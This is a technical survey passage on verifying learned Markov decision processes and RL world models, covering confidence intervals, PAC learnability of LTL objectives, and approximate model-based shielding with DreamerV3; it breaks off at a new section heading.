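The same interval MDP can help decide what to sample next. Suppose the courier has driven fast only 20 times and has not crashed. The crash probability could still be above 0.2, so a cautious policy, which plans for the worst case, avoids driving fast. In the best case, the probability of success is close to 1, so an exploring policy drives fast again and soon learns more. Many algorithms explore using the best case and then return the policy whose worst case is best.

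Schnitzer and colleagues built their learning methods into PRISM, and Volk and colleagues demonstrate Storm's support for interval MDPs.

### Narrower intervals from the same counts

Many tools compute the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which here amounts to Okamoto's bound for simulation runs. Solved for the error after N attempts, it gives a margin of

√(ln(2/γ) / (2N))

on either side of the observed frequency, where γ is the interval's share of the budget. Unlike the Clopper-Pearson interval, it is no narrower for rare events.

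For the courier's 900 attempts, Hoeffding's margin is 0.052 for every result. The crash probability could be anything from 0 to 0.062, and the worst-case probability of reaching the goal drops from 0.958 to 0.879, so the same data would no longer show that this probability is at least 0.95. Determining whether the requirement of 0.97 is met would take about 85,000 attempts instead of 3,500.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, surveyed such methods and recommended replacing Hoeffding's inequality. They also used the structure of the model to assign less of the confidence budget, or none, to some actions. Together, these changes reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude in their experiments, with almost no extra computation.

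### The first practical PAC algorithm

An earlier method with a PAC guarantee was impractical because it would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update on a consensus protocol with 272 states. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, made the guarantee practical by counting transitions and building a partial model from the counts.

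Their method can use even a few samples. Suppose an action has led to the goal once and to a dead end four times. With an error probability of 0.1, Hoeffding's one-sided margin for five samples is 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. The earlier method needed more than a billion steps to make its first update on an example this small.

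Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 models, in both settings. Their grey-box version is told only how many next states each action has, and finds out which ones by sampling. These are some of the widths of the final range for the probability:

| Model | States | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
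| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 0 | 1 |

A width of 1 means that the algorithm learned nothing about the answer. A width of 0 after half an hour is possible only if the graph determines the answer regardless of the exact probabilities. In such cases, knowing the support helps far more than additional samples.

Since the algorithm computes new intervals in every round, it also has to limit the total error probability over all rounds. Ashok and colleagues give the first round δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8, and so on. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many rounds the algorithm needs.

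### Intervals that adapt but have no guarantee

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, wanted a method that users can stop at any time and that still works if the environment changes. Besides PAC intervals, they use linearly updating intervals. Each interval starts with a strength n, which says how many samples it counts for. After N new attempts, k of which had the result in question, the bounds become

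new lower bound = (n · old lower bound + k) / (n + N)

new upper bound = (n · old upper bound + k) / (n + N)

If an observed frequency falls outside its old interval, the method uses a smaller n, the weight given to old data, so the interval can move or even widen. An upper limit on n keeps old data from dominating when the environment changes.

These intervals shrink quickly and can become too narrow. If the courier's interval starts at 0.0001 to 0.9999 with n = 10, then 450 deliveries in 900 attempts narrow it to 0.495 to 0.505. Chance alone typically moves the frequency in 900 attempts by about 0.017, which is more than the interval's width. If the true probability is 0.5, only about a quarter of data sets produce an interval that contains it. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that the learned model need not include the true MDP, and Meggendorfer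 and colleagues say this rules out a PAC guarantee.

The policies still did well in experiments. In every environment that Suilen and colleagues tested, this method was the first to find an optimal policy, though PAC intervals sometimes found one about as quickly. The worst-case estimates were usually below the policy's real performance. This is plausible because the worst case assumes that every transition is unfavourable at once, while the real errors partly cancel out. When the researchers swapped the transition probabilities partway through a test, this method was the only one to find the optimal policy both before and after the change. They left PAC intervals out of that test because the PAC guarantee assumes a fixed distribution.

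### Spending the same confidence in every round

In June 2026, *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* identified an error in many published versions of the loop. These versions use the entire budget δ in every round and stop when the answer is precise enough, which is the same mistake as stopping a simulation once its interval looks narrow. Their proofs treat the sample size of the last round as fixed in advance, but which round is last depends on the data. The paper lists six earlier works whose proofs fail for this reason, including one by Suilen and colleagues. It credits only Ashok and colleagues with dividing the budget between rounds, though their original program had a bug in this division.

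The paper uses a model equivalent to a biased coin toss to explain the problem. One action leads to success with an unknown probability p and to failure otherwise, so p is the probability to be estimated. The procedure keeps computing valid intervals for p until one is narrow enough.

Suppose each of the courier's attempts crashes with probability 0.0104. A tester computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval after every attempt and stops once it is narrower than 0.01. If the sample size were fixed in advance, the whole interval would lie below the true value at most 2.5% of the time. But this tester stops after 368 attempts if there has been no crash, after 553 if there has been one, and after 696 if there have been two, and in all three cases the whole interval lies below 0.0104. The probability of ending in one of these cases is about 4.4%, so the tester underestimates the risk nearly twice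 as often as the 2.5% limit allows.

Looking more often generally makes the problem worse. The usual intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√N, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed frequency keeps occasionally deviating from the true probability by slightly more than this. If the procedure never stopped, for some transition probabilities the interval would miss the true value at some point with probability 1.

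An invalid proof does not make the published results wrong. The paper found no case in which the programs based on Hoeffding's inequality failed reliably, because that bound is so conservative. For a single coin, the width of a Hoeffding interval also depends almost entirely on the number of tosses, so stopping at a certain width does little harm. Clopper-Pearson intervals have less slack and their width depends on the data, so dividing the budget correctly matters more when they replace Hoeffding's inequality.

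### Confidence sequences

Halving the budget in every round is correct but makes the intervals wider than necessary. By round 20, less than a millionth of δ is left. If every round adds the same number of samples, halving even prevents the intervals from shrinking to zero width. With Hoeffding's inequality and 100 new samples per round, the margin never falls below 0.059. Giving round i a share proportional to 1/i² avoids this and leaves about δ/660 for round 20.

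Confidence sequences need no separate rounds, because their intervals are all valid together with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler testing whether a crash probability could be q. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each attempt at odds that would be fair if q were correct. After each attempt, the capital is multiplied by the probability the gambler had predicted for the observed result, divided by that result's probability under q. If q is correct, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Ville's inequality). With δ = 0.05, the method therefore discards q once the capital exceeds 20, and the remaining values of q form the interval.

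For example, a gambler who predicts a crash with probability 0.01 can test q = 0.05. Each safe attempt multiplies the capital by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042, and each crash multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. After 73 safe attempts in a row, the capital exceeds 20 and the method discards q = 0.05. The gambler may revise the prediction after every attempt, using only earlier results.

The paper's best method applies this idea directly to the average value of the next state, which is used in the Bellman equation. It does not need a separate interval for each probability, so it loses less precision when an action has many possible results.

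In tests on 16 models, an improved version of Ashok and colleagues' algorithm needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model. The paper reports this as a 50-fold reduction, but the new method itself needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method, so switching to it reduces the number of samples about 38-fold. Much of this reduction does not depend on confidence sequences, since the old loop needed only about 6 times as many samples as the best method when it used Clopper-Pearson intervals and the slower division of the budget.

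### Probabilities with a common cause

An interval MDP allows each transition probability to vary separately within its interval, even if the same physical cause affects several of them. Schnitzer and colleagues get tighter bounds by taking these shared causes into account. They assume a known formula for each transition probability, with a few unknown parameters that appear in many of the formulas.

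Suppose the courier crashes with probability θ on one street and 2θ on another, because the second street is twice as icy. The data give intervals of 0.004 to 0.02 for the first street and 0.012 to 0.03 for the second. The second interval means that θ lies between 0.006 and 0.015, which narrows the range for the first street without more attempts there.

If the second interval had been 0.05 to 0.08, no value of θ would fit both streets. If the assumed formula is correct, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most δ, so it is evidence that the formula is wrong. Treating the two intervals separately would not have revealed this.

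The worst case should be calculated with the same θ everywhere, but finding the best policy under this condition is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow a different θ for each state and action, within the range that fits all the data. This can only make the worst case worse, so the guarantee remains valid. On benchmarks with up to 1.7 million states, they report substantially tighter ranges than with separate intervals.

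### Probabilities from a machine-learning predictor

Sometimes the transition probabilities come from a trained predictor. For example, a hospital may use a patient's age and test results to predict the probability of moving from one stage of a disease to the next. Each patient then has a different Markov chain, and the aim is to find how bad the outcome can be for anyone in a certain group.

*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) turns this question into one optimisation problem, whose unknowns are the patient's features, the resulting probabilities and the value of each state. The problem can include linear models, decision trees and ReLU neural networks. It is bilinear, and therefore hard to solve, because its equations multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values.

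Maaz and Chan's method finds the smallest and largest outputs of the predictor over the whole group. It uses these to compute bounds on the transition probabilities and then on the values. It passes all the bounds to a general solver, which finds the exact optimum up to 100 times faster than without them. Maaz and Chan released the method as a tool called markovml.

Using an interval for each probability would be simpler but less precise, as it was for the courier's battery levels. Suppose a predictor uses the road's slope u, from 0 to 1, and gives slow driving a goal probability of 0.46 + 0.08u and a crash probability of 0.004 + 0.016u. Steeper roads make both more likely. Separate intervals give a success probability between 0.958 and 0.993, whereas the exact range is 0.964 to 0.991.

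The bounds treat the predictor's outputs as the true probabilities and, unlike confidence intervals computed from counts, make no allowance for error. If the predictor underestimates a risk for a whole group of patients, the verified worst case for that group will also be too low. The method also needs a fixed list of states, so it does not cover neural networks that predict the next state directly.

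### LTL, and intervals that include zero

Robust value iteration can handle intervals that include 0 when the requirement is to reach a goal, but for LTL requirements the answer can depend on whether a probability is 0 or just very small. Suppose a robot at shelf B has to keep returning to shelf A, written G F A, and each attempt to get there succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.5. Even the lowest probability only delays the robot, so the requirement holds with probability 1. If the interval is 0 to 0.5, every attempt could have a success probability of 0, so the worst-case probability of meeting the requirement is 0.

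In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above 0. All models within the intervals then have the same possible transitions, so the checker can find the end components once, as for an ordinary MDP. It can then use robust value iteration to compute the worst-case probability of reaching a good one. The good-for-MDPs automata used in reinforcement learning also remain valid.

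In an unstable interval MDP, nature can remove a transition on one visit and restore it on the next. Because the graph is not fixed, the usual reduction to reaching a good end component can give the wrong answer. Bahmani and colleagues demonstrate this with a state that has two actions. The first wins with probability 1/3 and otherwise loses. The second lets nature send the run back to the same state, but a run sent back forever satisfies the formula. Nature's best choice is therefore to let the run leave the state, and the policy then wins with probability 2/3. A checker that only maximises the probability of reaching a state where victory is certain would count being sent back forever as a loss, so it would pick the first action and return 1/3.

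The correct model is a stochastic parity game, in which the policy and nature take turns and chance decides the rest. Every state has a number, and the policy wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Any nondeterministic choices in the automaton must now work against an opponent as well as against chance, so the checker needs a stricter kind of automaton, called good-for-games.

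The game can be far larger than the interval MDP because it needs a separate option for every extreme distribution that nature can choose. An action with 11 possible next states can have 2,772 such distributions. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes the exact answer without listing these options. The method scaled much better than the explicit game on two benchmarks where the number of next states grows with the model, but building the game was faster on a third, where each action has few next states.

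Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms for stable models on drone and space shuttle models with up to 14.9 million transitions. They argue that models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. Whether this holds depends on how the intervals are computed. A Clopper-Pearson interval has a positive lower bound once a transition has been observed, but the Hoeffding interval for 9 crashes in 900 attempts still includes 0. If it is known which transitions are possible, a common remedy is to replace a lower bound of 0 with a very small positive number, which must not exceed the true probability if the guarantee is to hold.

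A model can also look stable because a transition is missing. A courier that crashes with probability 0.01 per attempt has a 61% chance of completing 50 attempts without a crash. If it does, a model built only from the observed transitions would have no crash state, and its probability of reaching the goal would be 1.

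## Which properties cannot be settled by finite data?

If a transition never occurs in the data, the learned model can be completely wrong about one property and nearly right about another. Suppose a patrol robot crashes permanently with probability 0.001 at every step. The probability that 1,000 trial steps include no crash is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. In that case the learned model has no crash state, like the courier's model after 50 safe attempts, so it gives a probability of 1 for patrolling forever. The true probability is 0. The model also gives 1 for surviving 100 steps, where the true probability is 0.905, so the error is only 0.095.

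More data helps with the bounded requirement. About 3,000 steps without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that the crash probability per step is at most 0.001, so the robot survives 100 steps with probability at least 0.905. After 30,000 such steps, this lower bound rises to 0.990. Neither data set narrows the range for patrolling forever, because that probability is 1 if a crash is impossible and 0 otherwise. Only an observed crash would settle which value is correct, since any finite number of safe steps is consistent with a small enough crash probability.

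### Why errors stay small over a fixed number of steps

For a bounded property, the error in the answer is at most the number of steps times the largest error in a single step. The single-step error is the total variation distance between the true distribution over next states, μ, and the learned one, ν:

TV(μ, ν) = ½ Σ_s |μ(s) − ν(s)|

This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any set of next states. For the patrol robot it is (0.001 + 0.001)/2 = 0.001.

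Let d be the largest such distance over all states and actions. To derive the bound, run the same policy in both models side by side from the same state. As long as the two runs have been identical, the policy chooses in the same way in both, and one can pair up the random draws so that the next states agree with probability at least 1 − d. The runs therefore stay identical for H steps with probability at least (1 − d)^H. A property that depends only on these H steps can differ between the runs only if they separate, so

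|true probability − learned probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^H ≤ H · d

For 100 steps of the patrol, the two bounds are 0.095 and 0.1. Such results are called simulation lemmas. They hold for every policy, so the best policy in the learned model is at most 2Hd worse than the true best policy, because the learned model can overestimate the chosen policy by Hd and underestimate the best one by Hd. At 1,000 steps, Hd reaches 1 and the simpler bound is useless.

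The amount of data needed for a bounded property therefore does not depend on how rare the rarest transition is. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), learning a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling H multiplies the number of episodes by eight, but no transition probability appears in the formula.

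### Which LTL formulas are learnable

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that the only LTL formulas learnable with a PAC guarantee are finitary ones, which describe bounded properties. Their definition requires one algorithm that, in every environment and for any ε and δ, finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

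| Requirement | Formula | Learnable in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| No crash now or at the next step | ¬crash ∧ X ¬crash | yes |
| Reach the goal within two steps without a crash | ¬crash U≤2 goal | yes |
| Reach the goal without a crash | ¬crash U goal | no |
| Never crash | G ¬crash | no |
| Keep returning to the depot | G F depot | no |
| Eventually dock and stay docked | F G docked | no |

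Standard control problems are also unlearnable when written in LTL. Yang and colleagues express balancing a pole on a cart as G up, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there as F G up.

For finitary formulas, the proof adds an automaton that reads the run, gives a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts, and applies an existing PAC algorithm for episodes of fixed length. The negative half of the proof uses pairs of environments that a learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two jammed doors. Each push opens a door with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. In environment 1, the left door leads to the goal and the right door leads to a shaft with no way out. Environment 2 swaps the two. The requirement is F goal, and a robot that always pushes the correct door succeeds with probability 1 for any p > 0.

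The argument has four steps:

1. Until a door opens, both environments produce exactly the same data.
2. Any policy eventually opens a door with probability 1, and that door leads to the goal in exactly one of the two environments. The policy's success probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2 it cannot be within ε of the best in both.
3. A learner that has seen no door open can only guess. In at least one of the environments, its guess is wrong with probability at least 1/2.
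4. In N pushes, no door opens with probability at least (1 − p)^N. The learner thus fails in one environment with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.

Keeping this failure probability below δ requires

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 pushes if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is 0.000001. No number of samples that an algorithm fixes in advance is large enough for every p.

The construction extends to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a run with a repeating pattern, and the verdict can still change after any number of repetitions. For G ¬crash, this is a run that has been safe so far, since a crash could follow at any point. Yang and colleagues label the states so that the corridor repeats the pattern, one door leads to further repetitions, and the other leads to the continuation that changes the verdict. Satisfying the formula then requires choosing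 the correct door, so the same lower bound applies.

The courier's requirement, ¬crash U goal, is also unlearnable in this sense, although about 3,500 attempts were enough to verify it with interval estimates. Both results hold because the theorem is about guarantees that cover every environment. In the courier's environment, about half of the slow attempts end the run, so informative data arrives quickly. In an unfavourable environment, the interval can still run from 0 to 1, as it did for one of Ashok and colleagues' models.

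### Why tiny changes can reverse the answer

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved a related but weaker theorem, that one particular safety requirement is unlearnable. Yang and colleagues' proof covers each non-finitary formula. A later tutorial, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), traces such results to a lack of robustness.

In a version of their example, a robot can keep trying the front door, or move to a side room and keep trying the door there. If the front door never opens and the side door opens with probability 0.000001 per try, the policy of moving to the side room and trying that door forever reaches the goal with probability 1. Swapping the two probabilities changes each by only 0.000001, but the same policy then reaches the goal with probability 0.

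Discounted reward with a fixed discount, by contrast, changes only slightly when the change in transition probabilities is small enough, and PAC algorithms for it exist. This helps explain Alur and colleagues' result that no general translation turns reaching a goal into discounted reward. If a translation preserved near-optimality without needing the transition probabilities, it would turn those algorithms into PAC algorithms for F goal, but PAC algorithms for F goal cannot exist. Jothimurugan and colleagues add that even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot preserve optimality in general.

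### Knowing the smallest probability, or every possible transition

One way to restore the guarantee is to assume that every non-zero transition probability is at least a known p_min. A possible result of an action then fails to appear in n tries with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n, so if a result has not appeared after ln(δ)/ln(1 − p_min) tries, we can rule it out with confidence 1 − δ. Palasamudram and colleagues use this test to decide whether a simulated run can still leave a group of states.

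Establishing with 95% confidence that the patrol robot can patrol forever takes 2,995 safe steps if p_min = 0.001 and about 3 million if p_min = 0.000001.

If the assumed p_min is too high, the test can give false assurance. A robot with a true crash probability of 0.0001 per step completes 2,995 steps safely with probability 0.74, and the test would then rule out a crash. The designers of a dice game or a randomised protocol know the smallest probability, but there is no reason to expect that anyone could state in advance a minimum probability for rare faults in a physical robot. Palasamudram and colleagues' staged algorithm does not need this number, but it provides no way to determine when its guesses have become small enough.

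In the grey-box setting, a complete list of the possible transitions can settle the patrol question without any data, because it shows whether a crash is possible. But the list alone does not limit the number of samples needed. Suppose both jammed doors can open onto either the goal or the shaft, and the better door opens onto the goal 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. The list is the same for both doors, so the learner still has to wait for them to open, and the number of pushes it needs grows in proportion to 1/p. Fu and Topcu's (2014) early PAC algorithm for LTL uses such a list, and Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee also depends on how long the system takes to reach a steady state.

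Engineers can often list the transitions they designed. The list must also contain every possible fault, which is much harder to ensure.

### Knowing how long a run takes to settle

Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines the ε-recurrence time T as the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a group twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest of these times over all deterministic memoryless policies.

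If T is known, the loop at the end of a run of T steps shows what the run would do forever, except with probability ε. For a single policy, one can therefore simulate runs of T steps and count those whose final loop satisfies the formula. With ε = 0.01, the 18,445 runs from Okamoto's bound give an estimate within 0.02 of the truth with 95% confidence.

To find a good policy, Perez and colleagues use a model that assumes any action tried fewer than k times is certain to succeed. The best policy in this model either explores such actions or already does well without them. The required k grows with the square of both T and the number of states. They test this on a small grid where a robot must keep visiting two places and avoid a trap. The product with the automaton has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. With their settings, the theorem requires about 71 million tries of each action in each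 state to guarantee a policy within 0.30 of the best with 90% probability. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal, so the theorem probably requires far more data than the task needs.

In practice, knowing T is hardly easier than knowing the probabilities. For the patrol robot and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 steps, and anyone who knew that would already know roughly how rare a crash is. Perez and colleagues also derive an upper bound on T from p_min, but it can be extremely loose. For the grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, whereas T is 19 steps.

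### Limiting how long success may take

*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) requires only a bound ℓ on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the goal, with runs that never arrive counted as 0. For the always-slow courier, this distance is 0.50/0.51² = 1.92. If the distance is at most ℓ, then by Markov's inequality a run reaches the goal later than step ℓ/ε with probability at most ε. Ignoring these late successes turns the unbounded property into a bounded one, so the error bound for a fixed number of steps applies again.

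The number of samples in their theorem is polynomial, but it grows with ℓ³ and 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by more than 64. Some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable, because the only important choice may lie about ℓ steps from the start, and no algorithm can learn it without getting there. The distance ℓ can exceed a billion steps even in a chain of 10 states, if each step forward succeeds with probability 0.1 and a failure sends the robot back to the start.

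Users can set ℓ without knowing anything about the environment, an advantage over p_min and T. The guarantee covers only policies whose distance is at most ℓ, so ℓ acts as a soft deadline. With ℓ = 1, the guarantee would include the always-fast courier, whose distance is 0.997, but not the safer always-slow one. Svoboda and colleagues prove the guarantee for reaching a goal and leave safety and general LTL to future work.

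*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the idea to games in which one player tries to reach the goal and an opponent tries to prevent it. The players have to cooperate while they learn, because an opponent who always made the same bad move could keep the other player from learning anything useful. Each player runs a separate algorithm and sees the current state only when it is that player's turn.

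The distance is hard to define. In an example from Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, the opponent can either accept a gamble that reaches the goal with probability 0.8 or stall, which reaches the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. Stalling is better for the opponent in a game of up to 100 steps, but in an unlimited game it leads to the goal with probability 1. Five natural definitions give a distance of at most 2 here, which would suggest far too short a horizon. They instead take the fastest of the best replies to each opponent strategy and define the distance as the largest of the resulting times, which is 1,001 steps in this example. Their sample bound grows with the seventh power of this distance and with 1/ε¹⁰. They leave estimating the distance for a particular game to future work.

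### Discounting the formula itself

The remaining option is to change the logic. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, every temporal operator expires after a random time. For example, F with parameter 0.1 requires the robot to reach the goal before the operator expires, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step. In 2023, Alur and colleagues proved PAC guarantees for another discounted version of LTL.

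*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-learning Objectives Are Pac-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition for learnability. Roughly, runs that agree for long enough must receive nearly the same value, and how long is enough must be computable. Discounted rewards meet this condition. F goal does not, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before only one reaches the goal.

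Discounting requires no knowledge of the environment, but it changes the answer, as it does for rewards. The patrol robot satisfies "never crash" with probability about 0.91 if the formula expires with probability 0.01 per step, and about 0.09 if it expires with probability 0.0001. Users therefore have to choose a time scale, as they would with a step limit. A step limit is easier to interpret, since 0.905 is the probability of surviving 100 steps, while 0.91 is an average over patrols of random length.

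## Can a neural world model learned alongside the value function be checked?

Most of the guarantees for learned models so far depend on counting how often one listed state leads to another. A robot with a camera has no such list because it hardly ever receives the same image twice. Many agents instead train a neural network, called a world model, alongside the policy and value function to predict how the environment responds to actions. A model checker cannot analyze this network directly, so researchers have either sampled possible futures from it or compressed the environment into a small MDP that a checker can analyze. Both methods come with error bounds, but the published experiments do not establish that these bounds are tight enough to guarantee safety.

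### One loop trains everything

A widely used algorithm of this kind, DreamerV3, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and store the results.
2. Train the world model on the stored data. One part compresses each observation, together with what came before it, into a list of numbers called the latent state. Other parts predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends.
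3. Train the value function and the policy on runs that the world model generates.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

Every round changes both the policy and the model, so a check applies only to the versions it used. The data also depend on the policy. Training reduces the model's average prediction error over the stored data, and regions that the policy rarely visits hardly affect this average. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the policy almost never takes a certain action, which leads to a region where all rewards are negative. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, so the best policy according to the model takes this action every time.

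Step 3 makes such errors more harmful because it favours policies whose chance of success the model overestimates. Suppose the courier can also choose among ten shortcuts, each of which reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2. After ten trial runs on each, the chance that at least one shortcut has had no crashes is 0.68. A model that fits these data gives that shortcut a success probability of 1, so training selects it, and a check on the model also returns 1. Later runs will correct the model only after some of them crash.

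The latent states can cause a similar problem. In another example from the same paper, the agent reaches one state with probability 1 − ε and a second state with probability ε, and the encoder gives both the same latent state. A new action gives a reward of 2 in the first state and −2/ε in the second. With ε = 0.01, the agent gains 2 in 99% of runs and loses 200 in the rest, for an average of −0.02. The old policy almost never tried this action in the second state, so its data gave no reason to separate the two states.

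### Predicting value without predicting danger

Even a model that predicts values perfectly can be useless for checking safety. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same Bellman updates. For every policy π and function v in these sets, the learned rewards r̃ and probabilities p̃ must satisfy

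r̃_π(s) + γ Σ_s′ p̃_π(s, s′) · v(s′) = r_π(s) + γ Σ_s′ p_π(s, s′) · v(s′)

Grimm argues that this principle underlies the success of several systems, including MuZero, which plans with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the ability of such models to leave out whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage.

These models may leave out exactly the information a safety property depends on. Suppose the courier's only reward is 1 for a delivery, and a run can also end in a crash or with the courier safely parked at the roadside. Crashing and parking both have value 0, so a model that replaces every crash with parking gives the same Bellman updates for every function that is 0 in both states.

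| Always-fast courier | Real environment | Value-equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Probability of a crash | 0.053 | 0 |

The model satisfies P≤0.02[F crash], but the real courier does not. Adding a function that is 1 for a crash and 0 for parking would rule this model out. In practice, this means training the model to predict the labels in the safety requirement as well as the reward.

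### Sampling futures from the world model

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) adds such a prediction to DreamerV3. Unlike shields computed from an explicit model, this method needs no transition probabilities in advance, but each state the agent meets must be labelled safe or unsafe. The world model learns to predict a cost, which is C for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one.

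The agent has a task policy trained for reward and a backup policy trained to keep the cost low. It also has two safety critics, which estimate the discounted future cost under the task policy. Before each action, the shield checks whether the agent will stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − Δ:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model generates m runs that start with this action and follow the task policy for H steps.
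3. For each run, the shield adds up the discounted predicted costs and the lower of the two critics' estimates for the time after step H.
4. A run counts as safe if its total is below γ^(T−1) · C, the discounted cost of a single violation at step T.
5. If the share of safe runs is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

The margin ε allows for errors in the estimate. In the experiments, Δ was 0.1, ε was 0.09, and the shield generated 512 runs of 15 steps to check a horizon of 30. The agent could take the proposed action only if at most 5 of the 512 runs were unsafe.

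### When the estimate is reliable

By the main theorem, the estimate for n steps is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

and the world model is accurate enough. The formula is Okamoto's bound for an error of ε/2, which leaves the other ε/2 for errors in the model. By the finite-horizon error bound, the model stays within this limit if its distribution over next states is always within ε/(2n) of the true one in total variation distance. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, ensure this with a limit on the KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. (The 2023 version allows a total variation distance of ε/n, which is equivalent only if the definition omits the factor ½.)

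With the settings used in the experiments, the model's error must not exceed 0.0015 in any state. The 512 runs then give only 75% confidence in each decision, and 95% confidence would require 911 runs.

The training error cannot verify the condition on the model, because it is an average over the data and the condition must hold everywhere. For small finite environments, the 2023 paper gives a sufficient number of tries per action. For the courier's three states and two actions, the formula gives about 5.5 million tries of each action at 95% confidence. For camera images, a further theorem shows that the error in predicting the real state is no larger than the error in predicting the latent state, provided that the latent state keeps all relevant information from the past. DreamerV3's training reduces a version of the latent-state error, but this does not show that the error is below 0.0015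 everywhere. Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

The theorem doesn't cover the safety critics either. The shield can misjudge runs even with an exact critic, because the critic returns an average cost, while step 4 must classify each run as safe or unsafe. Suppose C = 1 and γ = 0.99, so the threshold for 30 steps is 0.99^29 ≈ 0.75. If every simulated run ends in a state with a 50% chance of a violation at the next step, the critic returns 0.5, which is below the threshold. All 512 runs then count as safe, although about half would become unsafe at the next step.

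### Fewer violations in experiments

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested the method on five Atari games, with 10 million steps of training per game. In one of them, Seaquest, the submarine must avoid being hit, must not run out of oxygen and may surface only with a rescued diver on board. They compared the method with plain DreamerV3 and with a version that penalizes violations and adjusts the penalty during training.

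| Game | DreamerV3 | With penalty | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The numbers are safety violations during training. Compared with plain DreamerV3, the shield reduced violations in all five games, by 21% to 97%, and the best scores were about as good or better. But each result comes from a single training run, and Rainbow, an older algorithm with no shield, had only 108,000 violations in Enduro. Thousands of violations remained even in the best case, partly because the world model, the critics and the backup policy all start untrained.

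The 2024 experiments used three simulated driving tasks with camera images and five training runs per method. In the first version, the task policy kept proposing actions that the shield replaced, and performance varied widely. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalised the task policy for predicted costs. On the easiest task, the shielded agent with the simplest form of this penalty had 9,354 violations, compared with 24,996 for unshielded DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty. Violations also fell by more than 40% on the other two tasks. The shielded agents learned more slowly and earned less reward, and the simplest variant appeared to become unstable when training continued for 10 million frames.

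These experiments show that sampling from a learned model can prevent many violations. They do not measure the model's error, so they do not show that the theorem's guarantee applied.

### Compressing the environment into a finite MDP

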